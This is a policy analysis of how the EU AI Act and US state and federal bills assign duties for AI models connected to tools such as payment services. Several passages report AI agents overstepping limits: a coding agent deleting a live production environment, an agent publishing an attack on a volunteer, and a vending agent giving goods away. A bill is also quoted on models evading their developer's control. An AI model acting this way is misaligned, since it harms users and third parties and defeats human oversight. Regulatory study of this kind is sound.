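Nobody can test every combination of tools. The firm in case A chose four tools, and from the 600 in Toolathlon it could have picked more than five billion sets of four. A tester would learn nothing new from most of these, because many tools do much the same thing. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* recommends looking at kinds of capability instead of specific tools, partly because one tool can provide several. A connector for the code-sharing site GitHub lets an agent both read other people's proposed changes and submit its own code. A tester could take a short list of capabilities, such as reading private files, sending messages, spending money and running programs, and try the combinations that look worrying. This would cover most payment services, including ones that don't exist yet. It would miss tools that can do more than their description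 suggests, like the page fetcher that ran code.

A new tool may also be much better than the one in the test. Su and colleagues found that Orchestrator-8B's scores depended heavily on which models it could call. A developer that tests a small model with today's best models as its tools could therefore underestimate it, because the models available next year will probably be stronger.

Some failures involve two agents that each work as intended. Suppose the agent in case A pays into a new bank account only after the supplier's agent has confirmed the account number, and the supplier's agent confirms any number sent by a known customer. A fraudster emails a false number to the agent in case A, which sends it to the supplier's agent. The supplier's agent confirms the number because it came from a known customer, and the first agent pays. Both rules look careful, and a test of either agent alone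 might find nothing wrong.

The Code lists collusion and poor coordination between AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) points out that the Code gives no guidance on preventing harm that arises only when agents interact. The Code also leaves open whether the model's developer is responsible for such harm. Both authors work at The Future Society, where they advise on how the EU should carry out the Act.

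Developers of open-weight models also can't see what people connect to their models. OpenAI says it uses significant computing power to monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools in its external deployment. Developers have no comparable way to monitor models that people have downloaded. The Code's official text requires providers to describe how systems use their model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The Code suggests other ways of finding out, such as watching public forums, software repositories and known malware. These might reveal a popular open-source agent, but probably not a private payment agent at a five-person firm. Even if the developer finds something alarming, it can't recall the parameters people have downloaded.

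Sharkey and colleagues would allow open release only if someone can demonstrate that the parameters are safe. They also say that behavioural tests can't show that a dangerous capability is absent, so their rule, taken literally, might prevent the open release of any highly capable model until researchers can understand its inner workings.

### How much a developer has to foresee

Gardhouse and Oueslati ask the Commission's AI Office to say exactly what developers must do about "foreseeable" integration into agents. Appendix 3.2 partly answers this by covering systems that the developer plans, considers or knows about, but engineers might build many others. A developer can work through a list if "foreseeable" means only known kinds of system, but the list has no clear end if the word covers whatever a competent person would expect someone to try.

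A payment agent is foreseeable, since such agents already exist. Ball and Ramakrishnan described a harder case in 2025, in which a capable agent uses a weaker model trained on unpublished biological data. Developers can hardly call that case unimaginable now, but they can't test their own models with a specialist model they have never had access to. They could test with a harmless substitute, such as a narrow chemistry model, and estimate what the biological model would add.

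The developer also has to foresee what the agent will do with its tools. Gardhouse and Oueslati mention Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which in December 2025 deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Developers should expect that kind of failure from an agent with permission to delete things. In February 2026, after a volunteer rejected its code contribution, an agent running on the software OpenClaw used ordinary tools to write and publish an attack on him. A tester could have spent weeks testing a model with the same tools without thinking to reject its work and see how it reacted.

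The phrase "known to the Signatory" gives developers a reason not to ask how people use their models, because they have less to test if they don't know. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to gather information after release. More guidance may come, since the European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

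The best reply to Gardhouse and Oueslati's question is that developers don't have to foresee everything at once if they keep testing. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the developer can define by time, inference compute or affordances, among other things. A developer must also update its report to the AI Office if access to more tools, or a change in how other systems use the model, has seriously weakened its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

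When the developer in case B must act depends on who adds the payment service. If the developer adds it after release, and the change is big enough to require an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before customers get the service. If another firm adds one, B's developer only has to react within a reasonable time after learning of it. By then, the agent may have been paying invoices for months.

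Incident reports can shorten that delay. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. It must also make it easier for firms that use the model to report incidents. A dozen reports about payment agents would show the AI Office which combinations of tools to worry about. Testers could not identify those combinations by searching through five billion possible sets.

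Learning from incident reports should work well for misdirected payments, which happen often enough to learn from and which a bank can sometimes reverse. For an engineered pathogen, the first report would come far too late, so preventing harm depends almost entirely on the tests before release and on the safety margin.

The reply also depends on the developer having these duties. The model in case A is below the EU threshold, so its developer doesn't have to do this testing unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk. The chapter places no duties on the firm that connected the model to a bank account.

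## How the EU AI Act treats a model connected to tools

The code of practice covers only part of the AI Act, and the firm that connected the bank account may have duties under the rest. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market, and the European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. A second set of rules, for AI systems, applies to the firms that build and use finished products. These rules mostly depend on what a product is for, and national authorities enforce many of them. Both sets of rules usually apply to an agent, because it is a system that contains a general-purpose model.

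### Which models are general-purpose

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to show significant generality, perform a wide range of tasks, and be capable of integration into many different downstream systems. The definition applies regardless of how the developer brings the model to market, but excludes models still in research or prototyping. It doesn't mention tools. Whether a model qualifies depends on what it can do and what others could build with it, not on what a particular firm has connected to it.

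A developer can't easily tell from this wording whether its own model counts, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission favours language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. (A tool call is also a piece of text, though the Commission doesn't give this as a reason.)

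The rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. The Commission describes several models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, that aren't general-purpose because they can do only a narrow set of tasks. Its examples include models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images or write songs. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does count as general-purpose because it can do a wide range of tasks. Chess and weather models don't meet the rule, since they generate none of the listed kinds of output.

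The distinction between narrow and general AI still affects how the Act classifies models. More compute doesn't make a narrow model general-purpose, and neither does being easy for other systems to call. The ecologist's birdsong model would stay outside that category even if every general-purpose agent in Europe used it.

### The 10^25 presumption

A general-purpose model can enter the stricter tier, for models with systemic risk, in two ways. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the 10^25 training compute threshold is only presumed to have them. In principle, a model trained with less compute also belongs in the tier if it matches the most capable models, but its developer doesn't have to notify anyone unless the Commission adopts other criteria. The Commission expects the level of capability that qualifies to change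 over time.

(The Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to a model's "reach". It seems to mean how widely a model spreads through the EU market, not what a system can read or change.)

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. It can argue at the same time that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission strongly advises developers to report anything that bears on the model's abilities, including "expected tool use". This is sensible because some of Claude's scores roughly doubled with tools, so a developer who reported only the scores without tools could make a strong model look ordinary.

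A developer cannot cite safeguards as a reason for its model to leave the tier, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the developer's argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A developer that had described a plain chatbot might well have to notify the Commission again after giving the model a browser and a code interpreter.

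### Designating a model because of its tools

The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the tier by designating it, if it concludes that the model is as capable as the leading ones or has as much impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and its point (e) covers autonomy and tools. On its page about agents, the Commission writes that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. The critics are therefore not quite right that the Act's model rules ignore tools.

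But the Commission may find this power hard to use on the cases that worry the critics. One firm's payment account would hardly give the model in case A an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models. A small model trained to direct stronger ones is a better candidate. Orchestrator-8B narrowly beat GPT-5 on two tests while calling GPT-5 for help, but the Commission would have to decide whether skill supplied by other models counts as the small model's own.

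It is also unclear whether "tool use" means a model's skill at calling tools or the tools that people have connected to it. A developer can test the skill before release but can't list the connected tools if anyone can download the model. Even so, a designation would place the new duties on the developer, not on the firm that connected the tools.

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model on this ground. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The duties begin as soon as the Commission tells a developer of a designation, and the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

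### Rules for systems

The Act separately defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve several purposes, either directly or as part of another system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) summarizes Article 3(66) this way. An office agent with a browser, email and a code interpreter would normally qualify. The same model inside a program that only reads invoices probably wouldn't. But the term has little legal effect by itself, because a system's main duties depend on how people use it and on what its provider says it is for.

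The Act bans some practices for any AI system, regardless of how much compute its model took to train. The European Commission lists social scoring, predicting solely from a profile whether someone will commit a crime, and recognising emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. For agents, it highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Providers may have to design safeguards against both. An agent that can read a customer's email has much more material for manipulating her than a chatbot she has just opened.

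Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has also prohibited systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks this rule if the system's purpose is to make such images. A provider also breaks it if the system's capabilities or functions make them a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The test applies to the system as people can use it, so a chatbot that gets its pictures from a separate image model seems to be covered just as much as one that makes its own. The duty to take precautions is the provider's, so the rule applies even though, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly argued, a model can't detect whether the person shown has consented.

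Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that interact with people or generate content. People should be able to find out that they are dealing with AI, and providers have to mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. An agent that writes to suppliers has to meet these requirements whichever model it uses.

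The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are either safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including hiring, credit, education and policing. Providers must have these systems assessed before sale, manage their risks, register them in an EU database and report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign a competent person to oversee it. Most AI systems are in neither group, and the Commission says most can be built and used without additional legal obligations.

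Tool access has surprisingly little effect on how the EU AI Act treats a model. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights it affects. Their table of common agents includes one that extracts data from invoices, checks them against orders and triggers payment. This agent isn't high-risk unless it also judges creditworthiness, which it could do without a payment tool. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can only produce a list for somebody to read.

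### When a user gives a general agent a high-risk task

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a company buys an agent to book travel and answer email, and a manager asks it to rank job applicants, who is responsible therefore depends largely on how the provider described the agent.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. The agent would then be high-risk even before any manager asked it to rank anyone. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service wouldn't change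 this if the provider's advertisements showed the agent sorting CVs. Tools could matter indirectly, since this use is easier to foresee if the agent can open the company's recruitment database. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them as a draft for comment.

Suppose the provider has excluded high-risk uses clearly and everywhere. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose, so the agent isn't high-risk when the company buys it. But under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), applies this to products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, where the user picks the task. The manager's employer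 might then need a conformity assessment and a quality management system for software it didn't write. Whether one request is enough to change a system's purpose isn't settled, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The employer could hardly meet these duties without the original provider's help, so a 2026 amendment requires that provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The requirement doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

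This exception may remove most of the rule's effect on general agents. A provider that doesn't exclude high-risk uses already has a high-risk product, at least under the draft guidelines, and one that does exclude them has probably been clear enough to avoid having to help. In the second case, the employer in the example would have a provider's duties but no right to the original provider's documents. Gardhouse and colleagues think the amendment partly solves the problem that downstream firms know too little about the models they use, but it seems to solve very little of it when the provider of a general agent has clearly excluded high-risk uses.

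### The one-third rule

A firm can also become the provider of a model by modifying someone else's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the firm has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third threshold is an indicator of such a change.

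For the model in case A, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses around 1% of the original compute, or 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the firm would have to do more than thirty times as much to reach the threshold. Connecting a browser or a payment service requires no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The FAQ discusses fine-tuning and other modifications rather than tools, but it would be hard to read the rule as making the second firm the provider of the model.

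The result is odd if the purpose is to catch significant changes in capability. A firm that trains a model for 40% longer would normally become its provider, but a firm that adds a browser and improves the model as much as five times the training compute would have done wouldn't. Under the Act, the second firm is responsible for a system instead. That works well if the Act imposes duties on the system, but for many agents it imposes very few.

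### What changed in 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

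The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, points out that the amendments didn't suspend the Act's prohibitions or its duties for general-purpose models. The model duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So for now, the EU's strictest duties to test and manage the risks of general agents come from its rules for models. If the EU dropped those rules and relied on its rules for systems, it would have to wait a year for the main system rules to begin.

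Some agents may be exempt for longer, because the high-risk duties won't apply to systems sold before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The regulation doesn't specify whether adding a tool is a significant design change, so it is unclear whether the duties would apply to a recruitment agent that went on sale in November 2027 and got access to the company's email the following spring.

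The amendments also gave the AI Office more power over AI systems. It is now the only supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever developed the model. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

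The AI Office can inspect a company's offices, impose fines, have a system withdrawn, and order the company to give it access to a system and explain how it works. It can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. If a national authority suspects a violation by one of these companies, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to reply.

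The amended Act uses the term "Agentic AI" in a new annex of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. The code helps to specify which systems an organisation may assess, but it doesn't legally define agents or create duties specific to them.

### Cases A, B and C

Case A involves two companies, and it takes five steps to find out what each of them owes:

1. The model generates text and took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so it is general-purpose. Its developer has to document it for the AI Office and for firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the licence is truly free and open-source, it can skip the documentation.
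2. The model is below 10^25 FLOP, so the law doesn't presume systemic risk. The Commission could designate it, but one payment agent would be a weak reason.
3. The second firm trains nothing and so doesn't become the model's provider. It is the provider of the agent, and also the deployer if it uses the agent itself.
4. Paying invoices is not a high-risk use. If the firm describes the agent as an invoice tool and excludes high-risk uses, the high-risk duties won't apply. If it advertises an assistant for any office task, they would apply from December 2027 under the draft guidelines.
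5. The agent writes to people, so the firm has transparency duties. It must also avoid the prohibited practices.

The payment account doesn't change the outcome of any of these steps. The agent would stay in the same legal class if the firm disconnected the account, but a new brochure might make the agent high-risk. Other laws still apply, including data protection law, which Nannini and colleagues list for accounting agents. But the AI Act doesn't require anyone in case A to find out what the agent might do with the money, unless the agent becomes high-risk for another reason. The AI Office is responsible for the model and a national authority for the agent, so the two companies also have different supervisors.

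In case B, one company has both roles. Training its model took twenty times the threshold compute, so the company must notify the Commission. It has little chance of rebutting the presumption, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The company has all the obligations of the model developer in case A, with no open-source exemption. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the code of practice, this work includes considering the model's tools.

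As the provider of the agent, B's developer is in the same position as the second firm in case A. With the same tools and brochure, the two agents belong to the same class of system. The AI Office supervises B's developer for both the model and the agent, but national authorities still supervise a customer that uses the agent.

The transcription model in case C is too narrow to be general-purpose, so its developer has no duties on the model track. When A's scaffold calls it, the transcripts influence what the agent does. Wilson Sonsini reports that the draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one for the high-risk classification if each system's output influences decisions, as when agents supply data to a system that makes the decision. If C ran as a separate service and A's agent became high-risk, an assessor would presumably have to look at both together.

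C's developer might then have a duty after all, because the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement has to cover the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. C is too narrow to be a general-purpose model, so its developer could avoid the agreement by releasing C under a free and open-source licence, even though a fraudster's voice message would still go through C to reach A.

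### Whether the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers agents but argue that it rests on assumptions that don't hold for them. Lawmakers expected a system to have clear boundaries when it goes on sale, its risks to stay fairly stable, and each responsibility to belong to an identifiable company.

They illustrate this with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. An improved version, with a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An assessor who had seen only the second trial in Anthropic's offices would have thought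 the system fairly reliable.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Like Meyers and colleagues, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy is the right test for agents, and they also doubt that consistency is. Their example is an agent that must weigh competing goals when it allocates scarce housing assistance. Robustness is closer to what regulators should want from an agent, but it is hard to achieve.

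Their second criticism is that a model's developer can't anticipate risks that appear only with a particular scaffold, set of tools and workplace, while the firm that knows the workplace may know little about the model. So nobody can finish the risk assessment before the agent is in use. They also expect trouble from dividing enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, and from the shortage of technical experts in government. Such trouble seems likely in Case A, which has two supervisors.

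The paper concentrates on agents that contain a model with systemic risk and also count as high-risk. The Act sets the most requirements for these agents, so the paper's criticisms should be more serious for an agent like A's, which may not meet either condition.

In its general guidance on agents, which was not a reply to this paper, the Commission says the existing definitions of systems and models are sufficient to cover agents. This is true, and Gardhouse and colleagues mostly agree. But it shows only that the rules apply, not that they require the right things. The Commission leaves open whether they do when it says it may develop further strategies for agents if necessary.

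By contrast, Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. For these agents, the law would be too strict to comply with rather than too weak. The technical standards that should tell providers what to do are late, and an earlier report by The Future Society predicted that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

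They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Such an inventory describes the agent's reach, and in case A it would immediately show the payment account. If the agent in case A isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require the firm to write one.

The Commission could change this without altering the compute thresholds, because it reviews Annex III every year and can add new high-risk uses under certain conditions. But it might have difficulty adding payment agents, because the high-risk category is for systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and an agent that sends a company's money to a fraudster doesn't obviously threaten any of them.

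## How US state laws and federal bills treat a model connected to tools

US laws and bills on catastrophic AI risk generally have no equivalent of Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so using or marketing the payment agent in case A for a new purpose can't move it into a stricter class. Most of them start with the amount of compute used to train the model. Under the main federal bill, a new tool can create duties for a developer whose model is already above the compute threshold, but adding tools can't bring a model above it. A competing bill would ban certain whole systems, including their tools, and its wording is broad enough that it may cover products people already use.

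### A revoked order and a vetoed bill

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order defined these models in two ways. The first definition covered large models with broad training data and many uses if they did very well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make weapons, or "could be easily modified" to do so. The second applied temporarily to the reporting requirement, until the Department of Commerce set technical criteria. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23.

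The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so the order was stricter with one kind of narrow model than with general ones. This makes sense if a model of genetic sequences can become dangerous with far less training compute than a general model. The lower threshold also suited narrow models used as tools. If the weaker model in Ball and Ramakrishnan's biological example had been trained mainly on sequences, the order could have covered it regardless of which agent later called it. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and the main federal bill has no special threshold for biology.

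The order didn't settle whether connecting a tool counts as modifying a model. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, it doesn't, because the tool changes only the system.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, went through two very different definitions of the models it covered. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. Training Model A took a twenty-fifth of 10^26 operations. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, the median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers need about 17 months to make up that difference, so a model of A's size trained in 2026 might well have qualified. If efficiency only triples each year, they need almost three years, and the model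 wouldn't have qualified.

The definition would have compared models on common benchmarks, but it didn't specify whether they could use tools during the tests. Tools roughly doubled some of Claude's scores, so companies and officials would probably have argued about whether to allow them.

After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly replaced the performance test with a cost test. The bill now covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. This excluded capable models that were cheap to train, which the performance test had covered. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, B would cost about $140 million to train, so a 30% fall in the price of computing would have taken it out of the definition. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only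 the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

The final version also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. This compute threshold is over seven times the compute used to train A. Connecting a model to a browser would not have counted towards any of these thresholds.

### Three state laws that Congress may override

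California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have since enacted laws on frontier models. The usual state threshold of 10^26 operations excludes the model in case A, whatever the second firm connects to it. New York's law also no longer covers distilled models.

These three laws may not last in their present form. A federal bill would stop states from imposing such rules on developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, names all three as targets.

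The bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July with support from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It is a stand-alone version of part of a broader proposal (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, was a discussion draft from June, and some of the changes between the two matter for tools.

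### Which developers the federal bill covers

The FRONTIER Act begins with the distinction between narrow and general AI. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It becomes a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any computing the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modifications, but connecting the model to a payment service does not add to it.

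The June draft also defined an AI model as the set of parameter values that turns inputs into outputs. That definition plainly excluded tools. The July bill dropped it and instead refers to the definitions in a 2020 federal law.

The duties of a company with a frontier model depend on the company's size. The bill measures size by the total revenue and AI development spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

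| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
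| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed outside body assess whether the precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

A company must exceed both amounts to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The June draft would not have covered it at all, because it set a minimum revenue of $50 million even for an ordinary frontier developer.

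The spending test resembles the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies, but it applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model, and their risk plans have to cover only their frontier models. OpenAI could release another small model like o1-mini and connect it to a browser and a bank without having to include it in its plan.

### When a new tool requires a new report

Tools can matter once a model is above the threshold. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or one with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how the model is deployed that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its three examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its parameters, and "adding a new feature".

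Connecting a tool such as a browser seems to fit because, like all three examples, it affects what people can do with the model. The browser could be considered a feature of the system rather than the model, but letting customers fine-tune or download a model doesn't change the original model either.

The second half of the definition is a bigger obstacle and is a little circular. A change counts only if it makes a risk assessment necessary, but a developer may need an assessment to find out how dangerous the change is. A code interpreter with internet access would probably count, since the model could use it to attack other computers, but an ordinary payment account probably wouldn't.

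A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria for which changes count. A short list of capabilities, such as running programs or spending money without approval, would settle most questions about tools. Until the criteria are written, large developers would mostly follow their own procedures, which they have to describe in their risk plans.

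The report must cover the model's intended use, restrictions, modifications and risk assessments, among other things, but it doesn't have to list the tools. It only has to cover risk assessments that the developer made under its risk plan, and only large developers need a plan. A small company with a frontier model could apparently publish a complete report without any risk assessment.

The bill makes it harder for the largest companies to ignore a new tool. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a substantial modification to such a company's "model, system, or operations", one of the few provisions in the bill that cover more than the model. If the outside assessor concludes that new abilities or changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must also send the government a new report within seven days.

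### Harm from a model combined with other software

The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to someone else for "combination with other software". A developer that sells access to B therefore can't say that it released only a text model and that its customers are responsible for everything else.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also partly about agents. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must have been doing one of three things:

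1. Giving help with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available.
2. Carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

A model can hardly do the second without tools. The bill therefore selects models by competence, using compute as a very rough measure, and its other requirements mostly concern what those models could do with reach. This approach is reasonable for B, but it does nothing about A, because A is never selected.

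The billion-dollar minimum also excludes most fraud. An invoice agent at an ordinary company can't lose that much, although a weakness in its model might cause a thousand such agents to lose a little over a million dollars each. Those losses would count only if they arose from a "single incident", and the bill doesn't specify whether a thousand thefts through the same weakness count as one.

Under one exclusion, the bill does not count harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software", such as a tool, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. This would exclude losses from a fault that makes the payment service pay every invoice ten times, but not losses that occur because the model accepts a forged invoice and orders the payment.

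This exclusion probably changes little, because the main definition already requires the developer's work on the model, or its use or release, to contribute materially to the harm. The June draft had neither the exclusion nor the wording about material contribution, and referred only to harm that was the "result" of what a frontier model did. The difficult cases involve several models. If model A runs a hacking campaign and asks model B to solve only the hardest technical steps, B has probably contributed a great deal, but its developer may have seen only a few harmless-looking programming questions.

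A second exclusion, which matters for agents that browse the web, covers information that people could find in "substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model, so an agent that copies a procedure from a public website is outside the definition. An agent that combines fragments from fifty papers into a working procedure is harder to classify, because only the fragments were public.

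### Restricting one tool in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would target tools most precisely through its emergency powers. If a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The order could apply to everyone or only to certain people, purposes or "channels of access". For example, B's developer might have to stop offering a code interpreter to unvetted customers but could keep its chatbot online.

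A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, though the Secretary could renew the final order after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Unless it stated otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned, pruned and quantized versions of the model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This covers distilled models better than the ordinary threshold does. But an order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would presumably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the parameters and connected them to a terminal.

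### A threshold that can only go up

The Under Secretary may raise the 10^26 threshold and the revenue and spending amounts, but may not lower them. At least once every two years, they must consider whether an increase is justified.

The official's instructions fit oddly with this limit. The threshold should cover the models that pose catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, and the official must account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. But those advances, like better scaffolds and tools, allow smaller models to become dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. An official who found that models trained with 10^25 operations had become capable of serious cyberattacks could report this to Congress and ask for a new law.

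A one-way rule is easier to defend if the main fear is that the law will gradually spread to hundreds of models, as Epoch AI's projections suggest it could. Start-ups would like to know that an official can't suddenly add them to the list. The European Commission can designate a single model below its threshold without changing the rules for everyone else. The House bill gives no official this power, and I expect it will be needed sooner than the bill's sponsors hope if training keeps getting cheaper.

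### What the firm that connects the tools owes

In case A, neither company has any duties under the FRONTIER Act. The model took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so its developer isn't a frontier developer, and the second company hasn't trained anything. The model in case C is too specialised to be a foundation model, so the bill wouldn't cover it even if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

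The developer in case B is a frontier developer. Its tier depends on its finances, because a training run costing a few hundred million dollars doesn't by itself bring a company's spending to $1 billion. If the developer connects the four tools before release, its first report covers the finished product. If it adds them a year later, it needs a new report only if the change counts as a substantial modification.

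Suppose the second firm replaces A with B and uses it through the developer's servers. B's developer has duties because it released the model for combination with other software, but the firm that combines them still has none. B's developer also doesn't seem to need to make a new report when the firm connects a bank account, since it is still offering the model in the same way. The firm may report an incident to the Under Secretary, as any member of the public can, but it doesn't have to.

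The result could change if the firm downloaded B and fine-tuned it. The bill adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run and, unlike SB 1047 and the EU's one-third rule, sets no minimum for the fine-tuning. It could be read to mean that a five-person firm that fine-tuned B for an afternoon had trained a frontier model, or to count only the compute the firm used itself. Under either reading, giving B control of the firm's money would not change the result.

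### What the states could still do

States could fill some of this gap. The House bill would let them regulate how deployers and users employ AI systems, as long as they put no substantive duties on developers concerning the training, testing or release of models. A state could require every company with a payment agent to set a spending limit, keep a log and have a person approve transfers to new accounts. Such a law would apply to both A and B and place the duties on the firm that decides what the agent may do.

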